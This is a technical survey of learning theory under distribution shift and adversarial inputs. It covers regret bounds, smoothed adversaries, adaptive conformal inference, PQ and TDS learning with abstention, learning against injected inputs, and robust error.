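A limit on drift excludes the day a competitor fails, a law changes or spammers switch to a new trick. Without any limit the learner cannot hope for a low error rate, so theorists changed the goal. In online learning, the learner sees an input, predicts its label, then sees the correct label, and this repeats for T rounds. Its regret is

(mistakes of the learner) − (mistakes of the best fixed rule in the class on the same T rounds).

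Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. It is low if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average gap per round shrinks to zero.

The Hedge algorithm gives each of N rules a weight and lowers the weight whenever the rule errs. In each round, it picks a rule to answer with at random, in proportion to the weights. The choice must be random because an adversary that could foresee each answer would label every input the other way. Regret is the expected number of extra mistakes the algorithm makes compared with the best single rule. On every possible sequence of T rounds, Hedge's regret is of order √(T ln N). With 1,000 rules and a million rounds, that is about 2,600 extra mistakes, or 0.26% of the rounds. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) builds on this bound.

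This guarantee compares the learner only with a fixed rule. For the filter that counts links, suppose mail is spread evenly over values from 0 to 10, and the true cut-off is 5 for the first half of the rounds and 9 for the second. Every fixed cut-off between 5 and 9 errs on 20% of all mail. A learner with zero regret may therefore err 20% of the time, even though one that started afresh after the change would make hardly any mistakes. The comparison also assumes that the inputs would have been the same under any filter, but senders who react to the filter might have sent different mail if it had been different.

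### Why thresholds defeat the online learner

Hedge requires a finite list of rules, but a threshold on a line can lie anywhere. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary begins with 0.5 and tosses a coin for the label. If the label is "no", the threshold must lie above 0.5, so the next input is 0.75. If it is "yes", the next input is 0.25. The adversary keeps choosing the middle of the gap in which the threshold can still lie. Any learner, random or not, is wrong half the time on average. After a million rounds it has made about 500,000 mistakes, even though some threshold agrees with every label.

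The Littlestone dimension measures a class's exposure to this strategy. It is the largest number m for which an adversary can choose m inputs, each depending on the labels so far, such that every one of the 2ᵐ possible label sequences fits some rule in the class. The VC dimension is defined the same way, except that the adversary must fix all the inputs beforehand. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) states the classical result that learning from worst-case sequences is possible if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they cannot be learned from such sequences, even though their VC dimension is 1 and they are among the simplest classes to learn from i.i.d. data.

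The adversary needs very precise inputs, since the millionth has a million binary digits. If the feature can take only a million values, the search ends after 19 forced mistakes. Rounding therefore protects a rule with one feature, but the number of forced mistakes can grow with the number of features.

### Smoothed adversaries

Smoothed analysis limits how precisely the adversary can choose inputs. Spielman and Teng invented it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is fast in practice but extremely slow on a few contrived inputs. *Online Learning* (2011) applied the idea to sequential prediction. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021), the adversary chooses a distribution in each round, and the learner receives an input drawn at random from it. The distribution may not give any region more than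 1/σ times its probability under a reference distribution, which is uniform in the paper. When σ = 1, the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches 0, the adversary regains full control over them. The labels can be as adversarial as before, because the restriction applies only to the inputs.

If σ is 0.01, the adversary can confine its inputs to any 1% of the line, but no less. Binary search then fails because, after 17 halvings, the remaining gap is less than a hundred-thousandth of the line, and the next input lands in it with a probability below 0.1%.

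The learner can exploit this by replacing the infinite class with a finite grid of thresholds and running Hedge on the grid. Every threshold has a neighbour on the grid that disagrees with it only on a short interval, and a smooth adversary can raise the probability of that interval by at most a factor of 1/σ. The proof is harder when the adversary adapts to the learner's past choices, because its inputs then depend on one another. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this dependence by embedding the adversary's T inputs, with high probability, in a larger sample of independent uniform draws, roughly 1/σ per round. If few of those draws fall where a threshold and its grid neighbour disagree, few of the adversary's inputs do either.

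The regret is of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), ignoring a smaller term and further logarithms. For thresholds (d = 1), with σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this gives a regret of about 4,300 mistakes, or 0.43% of rounds. Making the adversary a million times more precise, by reducing σ to 10⁻⁸, would raise the regret only to about 5,700.

This strategy requires the learner to know the reference distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) was the first to remove that requirement without restricting the labels. It achieved a regret of about √(dT/σ) and proved that regret of this size is unavoidable for some classes. In the example, the bound is 10,000 mistakes. Against the more precise adversary, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm was not designed to be efficient. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic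 Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that, in each round, adds random noise to the losses on past examples and retrains once. It does not need to know the reference distribution, σ or T, and its regret is d√(T/σ), which is √d times the optimum.

Guaranteeing that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable requires a condition very similar to smoothness. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) let an adversary choose from any fixed family of distributions. They prove that all such classes are learnable if and only if there is a single reference distribution for which any sufficiently rare region is also rare under every member of the family. If the condition fails, there are infinitely many disjoint regions, each of which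 the adversary can hit with at least some fixed probability. It can then put these regions in order and resume the binary search. For one particular class, a weaker restriction may suffice, and *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) characterizes which restrictions do.

Whether a real opponent is smooth depends on how it produces its inputs. Smoothness is plausible when measurement noise blurs what a sensor receives, or when no single person controls the inputs, as with patients arriving at a clinic. A spammer chooses every character of a message, so spam need not be smooth. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies one alternative model for such opponents, in which the learner can abstain on inputs that an adversary has inserted into an i.i.d. stream.

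### The weakest conditions for learning

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks what properties a data source must have for learning to be possible. The correct labels follow a fixed rule without noise, and any rule is allowed, however complex. Learning succeeds if the long-run average error tends to zero whatever the rule is. Hanneke argues that anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, so the ideal method needs no other assumption and succeeds whenever any method could.

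The condition is that, however the possible inputs are divided into a finite or infinite list of regions, the long-run share of data in regions that the first n examples never touched shrinks to zero as n grows. All i.i.d. sources satisfy this, and so do many whose proportions never converge. For example, a firm might receive English mail for one day, Portuguese for two, English for four, and so on, with the periods doubling forever. The share of English never converges, but both kinds of mail soon become familiar. A source that produces the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on fails the condition, because every input is new.

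Hanneke proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a model that stops changing after training, and for one that keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs. A single method works for adjustable models on every source that meets the condition, but no single method does so for frozen models, at least when the inputs form a continuum, so the right training method for them depends on the source.

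More sources become learnable when the learner receives the correct label after every prediction. Suppose the input is 1 once, then 2 twice, then 3 three times, and so on. A frozen model eventually receives only new values, but a learner that memorises each label makes at most one mistake per value, or at most about 1,400 in the first million rounds. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) proved that a source is learnable in this setting exactly when, for every division of the inputs into regions, the number of different regions visited grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The adversary's binary search violates this condition because every input is new and can be given its own region.

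Blanchard also found a method that succeeds on every such source, solving a problem for which Hanneke had offered $5,000. The method gives each input the label of the most similar earlier example, and deletes an example once it has been used twice. Without the deletion, the method can fail because a few misleading examples may repeatedly be the nearest match.

These theorems make the weakest assumptions of any in this area, but their guarantees are also weak. They give no error rate after any finite number of examples, and they do not cover concept drift, because they assume that the labelling rule never changes. An operator also cannot check whether the condition holds, since Hanneke proves that no statistical test, however much data it receives, can reliably determine whether a source permits learning. Blanchard and Cosson (2022) show in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*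 that when losses have no upper limit, learning is possible only if the source produces finitely many different inputs, in which case memorising them is enough.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A system that often errs can still be useful if its uncertainty estimates are accurate. Instead of one answer, it can give a prediction set, a group of answers meant to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The standard way to build these sets is conformal prediction, which works with any model.

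Suppose a model forecasts each day's temperature, and the 90th smallest of its absolute errors on 99 past days is 3 degrees. The prediction set for tomorrow is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. If the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true temperature with 90% probability. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but drifting data are not, and when the forecasts get worse, a margin of 3 degrees contains the true temperature less than 90% of the time.

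No method can restore the 90% for each separate day if the data are arbitrary. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out, the set would have to include essentially every possible answer. Coverage on average over time is achievable, however, and Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve it with a one-line rule. Let α be the desired miss rate and α(t) the miss rate the method aims for on day t. The set on day t is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α(t) of recent errors. Once the true value is known, let err(t) be 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and update

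α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With α = 0.1 and step size γ = 0.05, each hit raises α(t) by 0.005, which narrows the next set slightly, and each miss lowers it by 0.045, which widens the next set a lot. A short run in which the weather changes on the third day might go as follows.

| Day | α(t) | Share of past errors covered | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | hit | 0.105 |
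| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | hit | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89% | miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 93.5% | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | set includes every temperature | hit | −0.020 |

A negative α(t) makes the set include every possible answer. It cannot miss, so α(t) climbs again and is back at zero after five such days. Likewise, when α(t) exceeds 1 the set is empty and must miss, which pushes α(t) down. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days shows that α(T+1) − α(1) equals γ times the sum of all the terms α − err(t). Since the left side is bounded, so is the sum, and dividing by T gives

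|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

In the example, the bound is 19/T. After 1,000 days, the miss rate is certain to lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, whatever the weather did and however bad the model is. After 100 days, the margin is 19 percentage points, so the bound gives almost no information. A smaller γ makes the sets steadier but the bound looser. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the bound is 181/T.

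Those experiments include forecasts of share price volatility from a simple model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days. The paper examines 12 stocks and shows four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For example, the fixed method did not cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year stretches, the adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% by no more than chance alone would explain. It also did well on the other eight stocks.

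The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so all the misses may fall in the week after a change, when a correct warning matters most. A method can even reach 90% coverage with useless sets, by answering "any temperature" nine days out of ten and giving an empty set on the tenth. Newer work therefore also tries to keep the sets small. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recalculates past predictions whenever new data arrive, so that the interval widths are based on the current model's errors. In its experiments, coverage stayed close to the target, and the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

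The update also requires the true outcome. A weather service has it the next day, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the model's own predictions instead. Their guarantee requires a limit on the size of the shift, so it no longer holds under arbitrary change.

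Methods that protect against arbitrary change also perform worse when nothing changes. Over 10,000 i.i.d. days, the number of misses of a perfect 90% method typically varies by about 30 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 keeps the total within 19 of its target at all times, so it must keep correcting for chance, and its intervals never settle. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that any method with so tight a limit has this problem. If the total is allowed to differ from its target by an amount that grows like √T, which is 100 misses after 10,000 days, the disadvantage on i.i.d. data disappears, up to a constant factor. Any limit that grows more slowly forces a method to depart from the ideal sets more often. The paper's algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next result could break the limit.

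## Proved guarantees for arbitrary inputs when the model may decline to answer

A firm that installs a spam filter trained elsewhere may have no labels for its own mail and no idea how that mail differs from the training data. The online methods do not work here because they need the correct answer after each prediction. If the filter may abstain, a guarantee can still hold for any new mail, even mail written by an adversary who knows exactly how the filter works.

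A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a set of inputs on which it answers, and it abstains on all others. The idea goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but most later work assumed that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Those methods judge each input separately, so a spammer who finds one message that the filter misclassifies with high confidence can send it a million times. Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner examine the unlabelled new inputs as a group before deciding where to abstain, which makes a million near-copies of one message conspicuous.

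### PQ learning

Their model takes its name from the training distribution P and the new distribution Q, which may differ in any way. One fixed rule, from a class of VC dimension d, labels both. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It succeeds if, with high probability,

(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The learning model counts errors on Q but abstentions on P. No learner can guarantee few abstentions on Q, which may consist entirely of mail in a language missing from the training data. The model still limits abstentions on P because otherwise a filter that never answered would count as a success.

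The abstention rate on Q is guaranteed only to be at most the abstention rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. At the firm where Portuguese rose from 1% of mail to half, this distance is 49%, so a filter that abstains on 1% of the old mail may abstain on as much as 50% of the new. A filter that declines exactly the Portuguese messages reaches this limit.

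A second bound is more useful when old and new data overlap. If no input is more than 50 times as common in the new mail as in the old, the abstention rate on new mail is at most 50 times the rate on old mail. To guarantee a rate below 5% on new mail, the firm needs a filter that abstains on less than 0.1% of old mail. An operator can measure both abstention rates without labels. The errors on Q can't be measured this way, but the theorem bounds them.

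### Intervals on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is "yes" only inside some unknown interval. The "yes" examples in the training data run from 4.0 to 6.0, and the nearest "no" examples are at 3.8 and 6.3. The ends of the true interval must lie in the two gaps, so a learner that abstains in the gaps makes no errors, whatever the test distribution Q is. If the training sample is large, the learner also rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution P, because very probably few of them fall in the gaps.

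In the harder case, all 10,000 training examples are "no". The true interval may then lie between any two neighbouring examples, so a learner that answers only when certain would have to abstain on every new input. If the learner also has 10,000 unlabelled test inputs, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than 100 of them and answer "no" everywhere else. Since the true interval contains no training example, it fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the test set.

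The abstention rate is also small. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs, and an average gap holds 0.01% of P. The learner therefore abstains on about 1% of P, or just under 6% if the adversary has filled the widest gaps. Raising the cut-off above 100 would allow more errors but cause fewer abstentions. In general, a cut-off of k allows an error rate of k/n and causes an abstention rate of about 1/k. When k = √n, both rates are about 1/√n.

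### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser's algorithm, Rejectron, extends this reasoning to any class of finite VC dimension. It works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that the learner still accepts.
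3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on everything that remains.

In step 2, the learner runs ordinary training software on a modified dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled by h, and each remaining test input with the opposite of h's label.

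The true rule fits all the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate, including the true rule, disagrees with h on more than ε of the test set, so the error rate on the test set is at most ε. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, and a uniform convergence argument shows that it very probably abstains on only a small fraction of P.

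Errors and needless abstentions both stay below

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. Here "needless" refers to test inputs that came from P and that the adversary left alone. With 95% confidence, the bound is as follows.

| Class of rules | 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs | A million of each |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (d = 2) | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Linear rules on 100 word counts (d = 101) | 54% | 6.5% |

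The adversary may choose the test inputs after seeing the training data, the algorithm, h and the true rule. It may also add correctly labelled examples to the training set.

This protection requires more data. Without distribution shift, the error of a learner whose class contains the true rule falls in proportion to d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Rejectron's bound falls in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples rather than twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class on which no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

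Noisy labels further weaken the possible guarantees. If the best rule in the class errs on a share η of both the old and the new data, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and abstention rate will both be below √(η/8). For the spam filter with a 5% error rate, this limit is 7.9%.

"Beyond Perturbations" tests the idea on handwritten letters from EMNIST, a public collection. The training set was 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. There were two test sets of 48,000 images, and half of each was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the second, an adversary found one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly in each. The learner, the simplest relative of Rejectron, trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on those that look unlike the training images.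 With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors on either test set and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that judges each test input separately, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 76.8% on the set with copies. The experiment confirms that repetition defeats methods that work this way. It is weaker evidence for Rejectron, because it did not run the full algorithm and the adversary did not try to disguise its copies as ordinary letters.

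### Answers that are certain

Rejectron limits the share of wrong answers but does not show which answers are wrong, and a doctor may want a guarantee for a particular patient. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that answer only when the answer must be correct, provided the true rule belongs to the assumed class. They answer wherever all the rules in that class that fit the training data agree.

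Suppose the filter that counts links has seen legitimate mail with values up to 4.9 and spam with values from 5.1. Every threshold that fits this data marks a message with a value of 6 as spam. These thresholds disagree only on values between 4.9 and 5.1, and the nearest of those is a distance of 0.9 from the message, so if a sender changed its value by less than 0.9, the original was spam too. Balcan and colleagues call this distance the reliability radius and prove that no learner with the same guarantee can report a larger one at any input.

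Unlike Rejectron, this method needs no test inputs in advance, but it can abstain far more often. With the 10,000 "no" examples on a line, it would abstain on every new input. Even when P and Q are the same uniform distribution, a learner that makes no errors and rarely abstains needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles. Goldwasser and colleagues credit this result to Kivinen in 1990. Balcan's team finds better conditions for linear rules when the inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution, and bounds how much of the region of certainty remains when the inputs shift to another distribution of that kind.

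### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly searches for the classifier with the fewest errors on data that possibly no classifier in the class fits perfectly. That search is computationally intractable for many simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) sought faster algorithms by requiring less of the learner. In their model, TDS learning, the learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier, which must have low error on Q. If Q equals P, the learner must accept with high probability.

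The second requirement is weak enough that a TDS learner may reject all of a firm's mail because 1% of it is new, even if it would have classified every message correctly. A PQ learner would need a separate justification for abstaining in each region.

Fast algorithms exist for several standard classes of classifiers when the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution P, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. One method computes the average of every feature in the test data, then of every product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. It rejects the test data if any of these averages differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses that to classify the test data. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on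 the training data must also nearly agree on the test data. To extend this to the true rule, the method requires polynomials that closely bound the rule from above and below.

TDS learning remains impractical for some classes. For convex regions, when the inputs follow a bell curve, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in the number of features itself. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. For a common type of network with one hidden layer, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and suitably well behaved. The running time grows steeply with the number of layers, so the result does not cover the deep networks that companies use.

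### Why the coarse model is no easier

A TDS learner may reject all its test inputs at once, while a PQ learner chooses which ones to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans et al., May 2026) proves that the second task is not much harder when the training distribution may be anything, because any efficient TDS learner can be used to build an efficient PQ learner. The converse was already known.

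The construction starts by running the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier can label every test input. If it rejects, that is evidence that Q differs from P, because the learner would almost certainly have accepted a test set drawn from P. The learner uses m test inputs. If m inputs from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the probability of acceptance falls by some fixed amount in total, so at least one replacement must account for at least 1/m of the fall. Whether the learner accepts at that step is therefore weak evidence of whether that input came from P or Q.

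This gives a test that guesses the origin of an input slightly better than chance. The algorithm combines many such tests to split the inputs into regions, and reruns the TDS learner on the examples in each region. Each region ends up in one of three states:

- The TDS learner accepts, and its classifier answers.
- Nearly all the inputs there come from Q, and the model abstains. This costs few abstentions on P.
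- Nearly all the inputs there come from P, and the model may answer anything, because new inputs hardly ever fall there.

The number of successive tests grows with m², so the construction is efficient only in the sense that it runs in polynomial time. Its main value is that it extends an earlier hardness result to TDS learning. That result showed that PQ learning of linear rules is at least as hard as learning regions bounded by many linear rules at once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem with arbitrary inputs, even for two rules. A similar barrier remains when every input lies far from the boundary, a condition that usually makes linear rules easy to learn.

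### Two ways around the hardness

The same paper shows that linear rules become learnable in polynomial time if the learner can request the label of any input it chooses before it sees the test data. The learner draws random points from a bell curve, requests their labels, and averages the points after reversing the sign of those labelled "no". By symmetry, this average gives a direction perpendicular to the boundary. The learner then answers only on inputs that lie clearly to one side of the boundary.

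Nearly all inputs in a data set may lie close to the boundary. The algorithm therefore stretches the data so that a fair share of the inputs lie farther from the boundary, answers for those, and repeats this on the rest until at most a fraction ε of the inputs remains unanswered. For any Q, all the answers it gives are correct with high probability. The method is difficult to use in practice because someone has to label the artificial inputs, and a random list of word counts may not correspond to any message that a person could read and judge.

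The other approach assumes more about the training distribution. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a polynomial whose average over the inputs that the classifier marks "yes" is much larger in the test data than in the training data. If one exists, the inputs on which it takes large values must be much more common in the test data, so the algorithm abstains on them. It repeats this search, both for inputs marked "yes" and for inputs marked "no", until it finds no such polynomial. Each step removes far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution, so the algorithm rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution.

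This greatly reduces the theoretical running time for rules such as "spam if it contains these three words, or those two, or ...". If such a rule has size s and the inputs are uniformly random strings of yes-or-no features, the exponent of the running time now grows with (log s)² instead of √s. For a rule of size one million, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 1,000 to roughly 400, which is still too large to be practical.

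The method also tolerates rules that fit imperfectly. Let η be the permitted abstention rate on P. Apart from a small sampling term, the error on Q is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + best training error)/η,

where λ_test and λ_train are the test and training errors of the rule with the smallest sum of the two. If all three error rates are 1% and η is 10%, the bound is 21%. Allowing 20% abstentions lowers it to 11%. As in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, nobody can measure λ_test without labels from Q.

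### Inputs injected into a stream

PQ and TDS learners see the new inputs in advance, whereas a mail filter has to decide about each message as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model for this setting. In each round, an adversary either lets through a fresh input from a fixed "clean" distribution or injects one of its own. The learner answers or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only when the input was clean, and it is not told which inputs were clean.

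A learner that can abstain can defeat an adversary that keeps halving the gap in which a threshold may lie. Suppose the learner knows clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When an input falls in the gap, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the gap, so every mistake at least halves it. After about 20 mistakes, the gap is narrower than a millionth, and the learner starts abstaining on inputs inside it. Clean inputs fall there less than once in a million rounds on average, so the learner can ignore the adversary's inputs while almost never abstaining on clean ones.

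For a general class, the width of the gap is replaced by a measure of how many labellings remain possible. Let ρₖ be the probability that the remaining rules can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. Goel's team worked through these quantities one at a time, from k = d downwards, with a separate allowance of mistakes for each. The total came to order d² log T mistakes in T rounds, with order d needless abstentions. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues combined them into a single quantity,

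Θ = ρ₀ + Tρ₁ + T²ρ₂ + … + Tᵈρ_d.

Their learner calculates what Θ would become under each possible label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the higher value, so every mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts no higher than (1 + T)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3).

For d = 3 and a million rounds, the bound is about 144 mistakes, regardless of how many inputs the adversary injects or how it reacts to the learner. The expected number of needless abstentions is at most two. Lowering that limit to 0.2 would raise the bound on mistakes by about 24.

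### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner rarely has access to the clean distribution, and it cannot reliably estimate it from the stream, because an adversary can distort any frequency by injecting the same input thousands of times. Goel and colleagues solved the case of an unknown distribution only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues covers every class of finite VC dimension. It counts the sets of past inputs whose labels would become undetermined if the learner discarded those examples, rather than estimating probabilities.

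The learner can make fewer mistakes by accepting more needless abstentions. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, it can keep mistakes to order T^α and expected needless abstentions to order dT^(1−α) over T rounds. With d = 3 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means about 100 mistakes and 30,000 needless abstentions, or 1,000 and 3,000, or 10,000 and 300. The constants are not negligible. When the two are balanced, both are of order √(dT), or about 1,700, but the explicit bound on mistakes is nearly 12,000.

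No algorithm can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. The proof mixes inputs from many sources that look equally plausible, only one of which is clean. A learner risks mistakes on inputs from every source if it answers, while abstaining counts against it only on inputs from the clean source. Because it cannot tell which source is clean, it cannot save its answers for those inputs.

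The upper bound assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its injected inputs and their positions before the stream begins, as when someone replays an old collection of spam. For adaptive adversaries, such as a spammer who watches which messages get through, the guarantee covers only classes with additional structure. Linear rules qualify, but for p features the bound includes a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. With three features and a million rounds, this term exceeds 100 million even if the constant is 1. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is an open question whether all classes of finite VC dimension are learnable against adaptive adversaries.

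Seeing the label after abstaining matters less. A filter that quarantines a message may never receive its correct label, but this barely changes the tradeoff against oblivious adversaries. The algorithm for that case uses labels only after mistakes, which the learner can make only when it answers.

### Knowing when to stop

A robot or a self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions, and each one affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts PQ learning to this case. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in one environment, but only the situations, not the actions, from another. For example, a carmaker may have full data from its own fleet in one city but only dashcam footage from the next. The system should rarely stop in the old environment and, in the new one, should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

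Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses a small set of alternative policies that all fit the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently from the policy it is running. A symmetry argument shows why a few alternatives are enough. If K alternatives and the expert's true policy were random draws from the same pool, the chance that the true policy would be the first to disagree would be at most 1 in K + 1. An argument from game theory then removes the assumption that the true policy is a random draw.

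For deterministic policies, the number of recordings then no longer depends on the number of steps, provided the total cost of a run stays bounded. In this model, nothing that happens after the system stops adds to the cost, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over but not for an aircraft in flight.

### How far the guarantees reach

Most of these theorems exclude concept drift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. For example, after a customer unsubscribes from a newsletter, the next issue still resembles earlier ones, so Rejectron gives it the old label, which is now wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a fixed labeling rule is realistic in some applications, such as detecting illegal images under a law that defines them by their content, though they note that the law can change.

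Rejectron needs the test inputs in advance, so it does not suit a bank that must approve a card payment within seconds. This matters less where a late answer is still useful. For example, a platform can classify images immediately, run Rejectron overnight on the day's uploads, and send the rejected ones to a moderator. The platform needs enough uploads, however, because for some classes both the training and the test sample must grow with d/ε². The streaming model avoids the wait but needs correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues suggest branch prediction as one setting, where a processor guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. The true branch becomes known soon afterwards, and abstaining only means waiting for it. Even there, running time is an obstacle, because computing Θ typically takes time exponential in d.

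Abstentions may also fall unevenly on groups of people. A group that makes up 1% of the training data can lose service entirely while the abstention rate on P stays at 1%, as the Portuguese messages did. Goldwasser and colleagues warn of this but do not measure it. They give the example of software that infers gender from photographs, which has been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its makers trained it mostly on light-skinned ones. Abstaining on dark-skinned faces would reduce the errors, but it would also give the makers an alternative to collecting better data. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend a more diverse training sample, even if it costs more, or no machine learning at all.

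## Proved guarantees against limited manipulation of inputs and training data

To have a guarantee against arbitrary inputs, a model has to abstain on some of them. If an attacker can change each input only slightly, or controls only a small share of the training data, a model can have a guarantee and still answer nearly every time. Such a guarantee lowers accuracy or requires more computation, and it holds only while the attacker stays within the assumed limit.

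### Robust error

Suppose an attacker can change each input x only into inputs from a set U(x). If x is an image, U(x) might contain every image within a certain distance of x. A classifier's robust error is the probability that, for a random example (x, y), it labels at least one input in U(x) differently from y.

For the filter that counts links, suppose mail is spread evenly over values from 0 to 10, the true cut-off is 5, and a sender can change a message's value by up to 0.5. A filter with its cut-off at exactly 5 makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 10% because senders can move any message between 4.5 and 5.5 across the cut-off.

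No other filter does better. Each legitimate message with a value between 4 and 5 can be paired with the spam message whose value is 1 higher. Either sender can produce the value halfway between the two, where any answer the filter gives is wrong for one of them. These pairs make up 20% of all mail, so every filter has a robust error of at least 10%. If the set U(x) gives the attacker too much freedom, the task is impossible even for a learner who knows the true rule.

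### Verifying a finished network

Engineers often train a network on simulated attacks, which tends to lower its robust error. But an attack program can miss harmful changes to an input, and stronger attacks later broke many defences whose only support was that earlier attacks had failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore distinguish such defences from certified ones, which come with a proof that the network's answer stays the same throughout some region around the input.

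One line of arithmetic proves the guarantee for a linear rule. If the rule classifies x as spam when w·x + b is positive, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, and no smaller change to x can alter the classification.

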